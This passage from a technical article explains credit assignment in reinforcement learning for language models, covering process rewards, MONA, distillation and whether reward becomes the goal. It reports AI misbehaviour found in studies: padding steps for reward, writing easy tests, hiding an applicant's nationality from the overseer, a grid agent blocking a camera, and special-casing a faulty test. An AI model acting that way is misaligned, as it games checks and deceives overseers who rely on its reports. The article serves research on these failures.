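| Outcome-trained scorer | 31.2% | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Step-trained scorer | 34.4% | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With a single attempt at each problem, training on human judgements of each step did barely better than training on final answers. School problems take only a few steps to solve, so judging each step could remove little noise from later steps. The differences in the last column are too small to interpret, given how often the raters disagreed.

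The source of feedback mattered more when the model had not first imitated written solutions. In that case, training on final answers left faulty reasoning in 12.4% of correct answers, compared with 5.5% for training with the outcome-trained scorer. The scorer was trained without step labels, yet its predictions agreed with human step labels more often (85%) than with the final results it was trained to predict (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier than working out the answer, and warn that this may not hold in other subjects.

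Lightman and colleagues (2023), at OpenAI, moved to harder competition problems and collected 800,000 step labels. A scorer trained on these labels picked a correct solution to 78% of a representative set of test problems, significantly more than a scorer trained on final answers. They used the scorer only to select among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so that model had no opportunity to learn the scorer's weaknesses.

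### Progress instead of correctness

Correctness labels can be a poor reward for early planning. Annotators in Uesato's study were told to mark a step as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the answer. Every later step then counted as incorrect too. A step that restates the problem would therefore get a better label than a failed attempt that reveals the right approach, and the recovery after that attempt would also be marked incorrect.

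*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur et al., 2024) describes rewarding each step by how much it changes the solver's chance of success. Suppose a solver has a 30% chance of reaching the answer. Restating the problem leaves the chance at 30% and earns no reward. Trying a few small cases raises it to 50% and earns +0.2, even if the guess that prompted them is false. A correct calculation that commits the solver to a dead end earns a negative reward.

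Setlur and colleagues measure the chance of success under a different policy, the *prover*, which takes over after each step. They sample the prover's continuations to get training data for the scorer. When a model only writes text, the prover's chance of success acts as a potential, so the progress rewards would cancel if training added them all up. To avoid this, they credit each step with the final result plus its own progress, but not the progress of later steps.

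The choice of prover affects how much plans differ in measured success. One option is to give the agent several attempts and count a success if any of them works. If two plans succeed 10% and 5% of the time on a single attempt, their success rates over four attempts are 34% and 19%, which triples the gap. If they succeed 55% and 50% of the time, the rates rise to 96% and 94%, and the gap shrinks by more than half. If a prover solves everything or nothing, all plans get the same score.

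In one set of reinforcement-learning experiments, training with progress rewards needed a fifth to a sixth as many samples as training with a scorer trained on outcomes, and accuracy was more than 6% higher. These experiments used mathematics problems, where a prover, the model used to measure progress, can resume from any point in the text. Progress measured with the prover is only a substitute for the agent's own progress, because a plan that a stronger prover can complete may be useless to an agent that lacks the skill.

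### Padding and the worst step

*VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies trained directly on a process reward model's scores can exploit systematic quirks in that model without reasoning any better. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites earlier findings that existing process reward models typically fail to generalise to problems harder than those in two common training sets. Because the final reward is scarcest on hard problems, training would depend most on the scorer there, where it may be least reliable.

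*DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for abandoning process reward models. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether an intermediate step is correct is hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels are difficult to scale. Third, a learned scorer leads to *reward hacking*, in which the model raises its score without doing the task better, so developers have to keep retraining the scorer. DeepSeek found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding search, but considered these advantages too small to justify the extra computation in large-scale training.

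Repetition and padding are the simplest hacks. If each acceptable step earns 0.1 and a correct final answer earns 1, ten restatements earn as much as the answer. As in the bicycle experiment, the agent is rewarded for each move that looks good and isn't penalized for making no progress. Progress rewards resist padding when the scorer is accurate, because a restatement makes no progress and so earns nothing.

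*Stop Summation* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes another remedy, called PURE. Standard training values a step by adding up the later step scores, while PURE uses the lowest of them. If four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, adding ten padded steps at 0.9 raises the sum from 2.9 to 11.9 but leaves the minimum at 0.2. In the paper's experiments, summing the scores made training collapse almost at once, while using the minimum matched the performance of training on checked answers within 30% of the steps. The best model also received checked final answers for a tenth of its problems, which further reduced hacking.

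Under PURE, a single later mistake can still leave a good early plan with low credit, much as it does under an outcome reward. In the four-step example, the opening scored 0.9, but its credit comes from the 0.2 scored two steps later.

Another response is to keep the final reward and use the scorer only to supplement it. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, estimate how much each token influenced the process model's score for its step. They then add the step's score to each token's GRPO credit, increasing the score according to the token's share of the influence. When one attempt in four succeeds, GRPO gives every token in a failed attempt −0.58. A step score of +0.8 raises each token's total in that step to at least +0.22. A good opening in a failed attempt can therefore get positive credit, which most methods of reweighting GRPO's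 credit cannot provide.

Compared with GRPO under identical settings, the method raised average accuracy on seven mathematics tests from 48.0% to 53.8% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 26.4% to 35.8% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. These are the clearest recent gains from process rewards on single answers, but they are weaker evidence that the token credit was accurate. Wu and colleagues also tried a version that rewarded tokens for raising the step's score and penalised them for lowering it. That version did worse, although it should have done better if the attributions had reliably identified the helpful tokens.

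### Step rewards for agents

An agent's steps are harder to grade than lines of algebra, because an action such as opening one file before another is a good choice only if it helps later. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that process models for agents therefore have to use eventual outcomes to estimate whether an action was correct. Training a process model then involves the same credit-assignment problem as training the agent, although the process model can pool evidence from many tasks. The paper instead checks each step with a program, which confirms, for example, that an operation returned the declared type of result. An agent can't easily game such a check, but it can pass at every step while following a poor plan.

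Zhang groups learned scorers and language-model judges with critics because they all predict credit, and says researchers need to calibrate them against continuations or interventions before treating their outputs as more than predictions. Of the 42 papers Zhang examined in detail, 32 proposed methods that explicitly dealt with the difficulty of checking intermediate steps.

Some of the best evidence from 2026 comes from an agent that grades itself. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, have the agent write a short assessment of its progress before each action. A positive assessment earns +0.1, a neutral one 0 and a negative one −0.1. They tested the method on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments. One version of the agent wrote assessments but received no reward for them, so the effect of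 the reward can be separated from the effect of the writing:

| Model and task | GRPO | With assessments | With assessments and their reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, ALFWorld | 72.7% | 81.3% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, ScienceWorld | 42.6% | 49.3% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, WebShop | 32.0% | 49.2% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, ALFWorld | 86.7% | 91.4% | 96.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, ScienceWorld | 59.3% | 62.6% | 65.0% |
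| Qwen3-4B, WebShop | 71.9% | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ALFWorld | 83.6% | 92.2% | 95.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ScienceWorld | 64.0% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WebShop | 65.6% | 76.6% | 80.5% |

Having the agent write assessments before it acted added 8.2 percentage points on average, and rewarding those assessments added another 4.1. Most of the improvement therefore came from writing the assessments, which is closer to better planning during the task than to better credit assignment afterwards.

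Training also gives early and late steps equal credit. It sums the assessments over the whole attempt, combines the total with the final reward, and assigns every token the same GRPO credit. An approving comment on a good opening therefore raises the credit for the opening and for a careless step 30 turns later by the same amount.

Adding up self-assessments also encourages padding with extra steps. At full weight, a failed attempt with 20 positive assessments would earn 2.0, while a success in seven approved steps would earn 1.7. To limit this risk, Wang, Wu and colleagues give the assessments no weight for the first 40 training steps, raise them to full weight by step 50, hold them there until step 70 and fade them towards zero by step 80. They fade the reward out because it is not potential-based and would otherwise pull the final policy away from the real task.

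### A teacher's opinion of every token

*On-policy distillation* gives a model a score for each token without a separate reward model. The student writes an attempt, and a stronger teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each of the student's tokens. In a common version, the credit for a token is

log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

Suppose the teacher would choose plan A 70% of the time and the student chooses each plan half the time. Choosing plan A gets a credit of +0.34, and choosing plan B gets −0.51. Both credits push the student towards plan A, whatever happens later. In the opening example, where the plans succeed 60% and 40% of the time, the outcome reward pushed the wrong way in two out of five trajectories.

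This works because each token is credited with only its own score. *Beyond Imitation* shows that the log-probabilities of a model trained on demonstrations amount to a shaped reward, which is an underlying reward for each token plus a change in value. If training summed these shaped rewards to the end of the attempt, the changes in value would cancel as before, and the opening plan's credit would again depend on everything written after it.

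The Qwen3 technical report (2025) gives an idea of how much compute on-policy distillation can save. Starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning reached 67.6% on AIME 2024 in 17,920 GPU hours, and on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, and the quality of the teacher's plans is limited by that training. A plan that suits the teacher may also be too difficult for the student. If the repair agent writes such poor tests that plan A succeeds only 30% of the time, the teacher would still push it towards plan A. That could help if the student also learned from the teacher how to write tests, but would be a mistake if it never did.

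*Self-distillation* uses the model itself as the teacher, after it has seen feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) give the model an error message or a successful attempt, recalculate the probability of each token in its original attempt, and train it towards these better-informed predictions. They report higher accuracy and faster learning than with methods that use only the final reward, in areas including competitive programming and tool use.

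The extra information can be misleading for early plans. For example, if the feedback reveals which line contained the bug, there is little reason to write a test first, so the model's informed predictions may favour editing the code immediately. But an agent facing a new bug doesn't have that information and needs the test. The problem is smaller when the feedback describes how the attempt went wrong instead of giving the answer.

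*EP-GRPO* derives a per-token signal without any feedback by comparing the current policy with an earlier reference model. The final result sets the signal's sign. Tokens that training has made more likely get the strongest reward in a successful attempt and the strongest penalty in a failed one. If training has already made a good plan more common, a later slip that makes the attempt fail therefore penalizes the plan more than the tokens around it.

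### Cutting the link to later outcomes

Step-level judgement is also used to keep later outcomes from affecting the rewards for earlier steps. Uesato and colleagues describe an assistant trained for total user satisfaction, which might learn to steer users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead evaluate each action when it happens, a later change in users' preferences cannot increase the reward for the action that caused it, and so cannot lead training to strengthen that action.

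Farquhar and colleagues (2025) developed this idea into *MONA*, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Each step is trained only on its own immediate reward, which includes an overseer's approval. The overseer can approve a step because it seems likely to help later, but what actually happens later does not affect the step's credit.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, with a reward for passing its own tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write easy tests. Better credit assignment would have made this worse, because the easy tests helped earn the later reward. Under MONA, approval alone determined the credit for the tests, and the model did not learn to make them easy. In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on it, under a reward that favoured some nationalities. Ordinary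 training led it to hide the applicant's nationality in the summary so that it could use it when making the decision, and MONA prevented this.

The third experiment used longer tasks in a grid world. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would detect the box and end the task. An ordinary agent learned to block the camera with a box and push in more boxes for extra reward. The MONA agent pushed in only one box, so it collected less of the measured reward.

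In that task, the agent lost only reward that the designers did not want it to earn. In others, MONA would give up real performance, because an agent trained with it cannot learn from success that an unfamiliar opening works. The experiments are too small to show how much performance would be lost on long tasks, since the two with language models had only two steps each. The loss depends on whether the overseer can recognise the better plan, as with the plans that succeed 55% and 50% of the time. An overseer who recognises the 55% plan as better can teach it without the 1,600 trajectories that the outcome reward needs. If the overseer prefers the 50% plan, the agent will keep learning that plan however often the other succeeds, unless the overseer studies the results and revises its judgement.

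## Arguments about which inner computations get strengthened

Most of the evidence so far concerns plans that appear in text or actions. Training on a final reward also changes the computation inside the network that made those plans likely. Researchers disagree about which computations grow stronger, and especially about whether training teaches a model to pursue reward for its own sake.

### Two routes back to an early computation

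At each token, a transformer language model builds an internal state, a long list of numbers, and uses it to calculate the probabilities of the next token. Later positions can also use the states at earlier ones through a mechanism called *attention*. A computation at an early position can therefore affect the token the model writes there, and can also affect tokens thousands of positions later without leaving any trace in the text.

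Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, separate these effects by imagining that each position has its own copy of the network's weights. If θᵢ is the copy at position i and ℓⱼ is the loss on the token predicted at position j, the full gradient is

sum over all i, and over all j from i onward, of ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

The terms with j = i come from the token predicted at position i, and those with j > i come from later tokens and reach position i through attention.

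Wu and colleagues analysed models that learn to predict existing text, but the same split applies to policy gradients. Under GRPO, every token in a rollout has the same credit A, so the push on the computation at position i is

A × ∇ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ) + A × (sum over later tokens j of ∇ log π(aⱼ | sⱼ))

with both gradients taken with respect to θᵢ. Suppose that while reading a bug report, the repair agent forms an internal representation of the fault as a date-handling error. After a successful attempt, the first term strengthens this representation if it made the agent likelier to write a test. The second term strengthens it if it made the correct edit likelier two hundred steps later, even if it had no effect on the opening plan.

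Both terms are part of the exact gradient, so both are correct on average, and under GRPO the noise in A affects both. If training instead gives each step its own credit, the two routes can push an early computation in opposite directions. In the attempt with the deleted file, ideal credit is +0.1 for the plan and −0.5 for the deletion. If an early misreading made both more likely, the plan's credit would strengthen it while the deletion's credit would weaken it. More accurate credit for late steps can therefore also improve early computations.

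### Testing whether the second route matters

To measure the second route, Wu and colleagues blocked it with *myopic training*, in which the loss on a later token cannot change the computation at earlier positions. They first used an artificial task in which the model receives a random number x and a switch at each position. The correct output is x when the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions when it is on. The model can prepare by calculating sin(10x) for each number as it arrives, although that does not help with the current output.

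Small transformers with ordinary training learned to do this even when the switch was on at only 1% of positions, so about 90% of the stored values were never needed. Their loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic models. A model that always answered zero would have had a loss of 1.26.

The effect was much smaller in ordinary language. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model had a prediction error of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. Removing all access to earlier positions raised the error to 5.33. Wu and colleagues conclude that small models mostly reuse features that were already helping to predict the next token, which they call *breadcrumbs*. In a second set of models, the performance loss from myopic training grew with model size, up to the largest model tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters. The language experiments used sequences of only 64 tokens, so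 they provide little evidence about plans that have to last for thousands.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add the effect of shared weights. A real transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation that it learns because it helps in one place also appears in others. They measured each effect in OthelloGPT, a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for how much each signal contributed to the model's internal record of the board:

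| Source of the training signal | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| The next move | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Later moves, through attention | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Other paths, through shared weights | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For squares that did not matter yet, the signal came more from shared weights than from later moves. But models trained without the signal from later moves could not learn one of the toy tasks, which needs two successive steps of attention.

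In both studies, every position had its own correct answer to learn from. An outcome reward multiplies all the terms by the same noisy number, so the second route may be much less reliable in reinforcement learning than in these studies.

### The update cannot see reasons

The reward affects the update only through the credit assigned to the sampled tokens. The rest of the update depends on which weight changes would have made those tokens more likely, whether or not they caused the success.

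Suppose two internal signals feed into the agent's choice of plan A, each through its own adjustable weight. One is active when the bug report omits the line number, the other when the report is long. In Williams's two-option case, the push on each weight is

(r − b) × (y − p) × (strength of the signal)

If both signals have strength 1 and the agent succeeds with plan A, both weights increase by 0.25, even if the weight on report length started at zero and so length played no part in the choice. The update therefore strengthens computations that would have favoured the sampled tokens, including some that had no influence on them.

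Averaging over tasks can separate the effect of a missing line number from the effect of report length. Suppose half the reports lack a line number, and testing first raises the success rate by 10 percentage points on those and lowers it by 10 on the rest. The weight on the missing line number then gets an average push of +0.0125. If long reports are equally common in both groups, the average push on the weight for length is zero. But if every long report in training lacks a line number and every short one includes it, both weights get +0.0125, and no number of trajectories will separate them. The agent would then tend to test first on any long report, including those with a line number, where testing first does harm.

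### Random and systematic error

Abram Demski's essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* notes that the mistaken updates in a policy gradient cancel out on average. It also describes the bucket brigade, an early method in which small rules passed reward back to the rules that had activated them. Parasitic rules accumulated reward by activating useful rules without contributing anything. More experience did not fix this, because the credit was wrong on average.

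Policy gradients do not have that flaw, but they can still reinforce a thought that has no merit of its own because it changes what the model tends to write next. Suppose plans A and B succeed 55% and 50% of the time, and the agent opens half its attempts with a stock phrase. It chooses plan A in 70% of attempts with the phrase and 30% of attempts without it. Attempts with the phrase therefore succeed 53.5% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the others, so the phrase gets an average push of +0.005.

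The next table compares this with the random error in the push for a phrase that has no connection to either plan:

| Trajectories | Typical random error | Average push for the connected phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00025 | 0.005 |

Crediting the phrase is correct by the standard of the policy gradient, because the phrase raises the success rate under the current policy. It is a mistake only if the aim is to strengthen whatever makes plan A work. If the agent later learns to choose plan A with or without the phrase, the phrase stops getting credit, but the reward does not train the agent to drop it.

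Faulty scoring can also produce both kinds of error. *X-Coder* (2026), which trains models on competitive programming, estimates that 5.27% of its test labels are wrong. All eight rollouts for a problem are scored on the same tests, so an error that shifts their scores equally partly cancels when GRPO compares them, but an error that depends on the solution does not. If a faulty test accepts only programs with a certain mistake, training repeatedly rewards the reasoning that leads to that mistake.

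### General habits and particular plans

Detecting a five-point difference in success rate takes roughly 1,600 trajectories. For a habit that applies to every task, such as reproducing a bug first, just over three updates of 512 rollouts provide that many. But the only evidence about which lemma works better for a particular theorem comes from attempts at that theorem. With eight attempts per pass, there would still be a 33% chance after ten passes that the updates, on average, favoured the worse lemma.

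A small general benefit can even get more reliable credit than a large specific one. Take a training run with 10,000 problems and eight attempts at each, and assume that the agent tries each option half the time:

| Choice | Benefit | Relevant trajectories | Chance that the average push is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A habit used on every problem | 1 percentage point | 80,000 | 0.2% |
| A plan for one problem | 40 percentage points | 8 | 11% |

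It follows from the noise calculations that outcome rewards should strengthen general planning habits more reliably than particular plans. None of the training experiments described so far tests this directly, but the large effect of the opening word "Alright" is consistent with it.

The inference also depends on which choices the network makes using the same computation. Converting a base-16 number to decimal may be a plan for one problem, but it is also an example of rewriting a problem in a more familiar form. If the network uses the same computation for this conversion and for other such rewrites, thousands of other problems provide evidence about whether that computation helps. If a plan has nothing in common with the rest of training, the only evidence about it comes from the few attempts that use it.

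The same arithmetic helps useless habits. The stock phrase improves success by only 2 percentage points, so it takes about 10,000 trajectories for the effect to reach two standard errors. A phrase used in every task would appear in that many trajectories, but a phrase tied to one problem never would.

### Does reward become the goal?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that people often misunderstand what reward does to a trained agent. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* quotes his two main claims. The first is that trained agents will not come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake. The second is that reward works by "chiseling cognition into the agent's network", so it doesn't express how good an outcome is.

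If a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations its network used beforehand to recognise rubbish and guide its arm. Turner argues that the robot therefore learns to put rubbish away, and that it would learn to seek reward only if computations about reward had also helped to produce its actions.

Critics reply that a training rule with no goal can still produce a policy that pursues reward. Suppose one of two levers gives a reward, and the rewarded lever changes from time to time. A simple network with no memory learns to pull the rewarded lever and keeps pulling it after a change, until further training alters its weights. A recurrent network that receives its recent rewards as input can learn to switch levers after a few failures, without further changes to its weights. The same policy-gradient rule can train both networks, but the second has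 learned to use reward to decide what to do.

The lever example refutes the broad claim that policy gradients cannot produce reward-pursuing agents, but not the narrower claim that *Reward is the optimization target* defends, which is that a policy trained with current methods does not necessarily act to maximise its reward function. A commenter there distinguishes several claims that people confuse. An agent might maximise the function its designers wrote or the number stored in its reward system. It might aim at this explicitly or only behave as if it did, and the claim might cover today's systems or all future ones.

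The second lever network learned to track reward because its input included past rewards and the correct lever kept changing. A language-model agent's input usually doesn't include its training reward, but it often includes tests, error messages and instructions that indicate how its work will be scored. Its pretraining text also describes tests and graders. Thoughts about scoring can therefore occur from the first reinforcement learning update, which weakens the argument that training will have no such thoughts to strengthen.

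### Thoughts about what will be scored

Debugging a program and proving a theorem need different skills, but in both it may help to ask what the grader will check. If so, reward would strengthen thoughts about scoring in every task, as it would any general habit.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes this in terms of selection. It defines a motivation by behaviour, as a pattern that favours actions expected to lead to a particular result, and makes no claim about mechanisms inside the network. An AI that seeks reward, one with a collection of context-dependent habits and one with an almost arbitrary long-term goal could all behave in ways that training rewards, so high reward does not show which motivation an AI has.

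A mathematical version appears in *Physics of RL* (2026), which divides attempts into those with reasoning about reward and those without. The expected reward on one kind of task is

p × R + (1 − p) × L

where p is the share of attempts with such reasoning, R is their average reward, and L is the average reward of the others. The pressure to raise p is then p(1 − p)(R − L), the same expression as for the two plans. If reasoning about reward adds 5 percentage points but occurs in only 2% of attempts, the pressure is 0.001, compared with 0.0125 if it occurs in half of them.

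Meanwhile, the model also learns local skills, which raise L and may close the gap before p has grown much. The outcome depends on how well each kind of learning transfers to other tasks. If reasoning about reward transfers well and local skills hardly transfer, each new kind of task speeds up the learning of reward reasoning but not of local skills. In these simulations, reward-seeking then takes over once the training tasks are diverse enough, and it needs more diversity when such reasoning is rarer at the start.

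Accounting for noise leads to a similar conclusion. With p at 2% and a benefit of 5 points, the gap reaches two standard errors after about 20,000 attempts. One environment with 1,000 attempts would not provide enough evidence, but twenty such environments could if training on them all updated the same computation.

*Physics of RL* cites cases in which reward-seeking reasoning emerged in real training, but it warns against taking the details of its model seriously. The model sorts every attempt into two classes, adds transfer between tasks linearly, and assumes that local skills do not improve reward-seeking. The essay proposes measuring these quantities in small language models before applying the theory to large ones.

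The argument also depends on R staying above L, which is its most doubtful assumption. If thinking about the grader leads to the same work as thinking about the task, R equals L and the average push is zero, however often the thought occurs. A commenter on *Physics of RL* makes this point about reward-seeking that merely relies on local skill. Thoughts about scoring have a consistent advantage only if they change what the agent does, for example by leading it to notice an unstated requirement or a test it can cheat. Better graders would reduce the benefit of cheating but not of noticing requirements.

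Even a consistent advantage would not distinguish reward-seeking from other computations. Another commenter notes that arithmetic is also useful across many tasks. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that the assumptions behind reward-seeking support several related motivations equally well. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) acknowledges that the selection argument leaves out how an AI's motivations might change as it reflects on them.

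### Good outcomes with the wrong reasoning

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) tested whether training on good outcomes alone can strengthen reasoning that leads to bad ones. The model, GPT-4o-mini, had to write short programs and could see the tests, one of which was wrong. It could pass the wrong test only by writing a special case for it, which counted as a hack. The experiment had four steps:

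1. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases. It then hacked 28% of the time.
2. The team sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, and removed any remaining hacks with a language-model judge and by hand. This left 146 examples.
3. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these examples with the original prompt and another copy with the encouragement to hack removed.
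4. They tested both copies on new problems of the same kind.

The copy trained with the original prompt hacked less than before. The copy trained without the encouragement hacked significantly more, although none of the programs in its training data contained a hack.

The reasoning in those examples showed more signs of gaming the tests than the programs did. Half mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% identified a test as wrong. In one case, the model considered building a workaround for the faulty tests before writing the correct function.

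The sizes of the pushes may explain the result. Training the model to imitate a choice it makes with probability p pushes it towards that choice with a strength proportional to 1 − p. Suppose that without the encouragement, the model thinks about passing the tests 5% of the time and writes an honest program 90% of the time. Each example of test-focused reasoning then pushes with a strength of 0.95, and each honest program with a strength of 0.10. A commenter similarly suggested that training changed the reasoning more because the model was less inclined towards this reasoning than towards these answers.

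An increase in test-focused reasoning can outweigh the effect of honesty training. Suppose the model hacks 40% of the time after such reasoning and 5% of the time otherwise. If 5% of attempts contain the reasoning, the overall hack rate is about 7%. If training raises that share to 32% and cuts both hack rates by a quarter, the overall rate still rises to about 12%.

Azarbal and colleagues also trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. Hacking increased in GPT-4o but decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high hack rates. In every model, removing the encouragement led to more hacking than keeping it. The effect therefore cannot depend entirely on hidden statistical traces that only a copy of the same model would pick up.

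Turner regards the result as support for his view that reward strengthens the computations that precede it. A commenter argues that training clearly made the written reasoning more common, since the model learned to imitate text that included it. But training may not have strengthened the hidden computation that originally produced the text, because gradient updates tend toward the easiest way to make the same tokens likelier. Azarbal and colleagues agreed that training on the programs without the reasoning would be a valuable further test.

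The experiment also differs from ordinary reinforcement learning because the model wrote the examples under one prompt and learned to produce them under another. As a result, the training data contained far more test-focused reasoning than the model would have written by itself. The team says this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

With the same illustrative numbers, ordinary training would have the opposite effect. If the model wrote its own attempts without the encouragement and the team discarded every hack, test-focused reasoning would appear in about 3% of the remaining attempts, down from 5%, because it leads to hacks more often. A method that penalised the hacks would discourage it further. With accurate outcome rewards, test-focused reasoning would become more common only if it also helped the model succeed honestly, for instance by making it read the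 requirements more carefully. The model could then carry the habit into tasks where the scoring misses some hacks.
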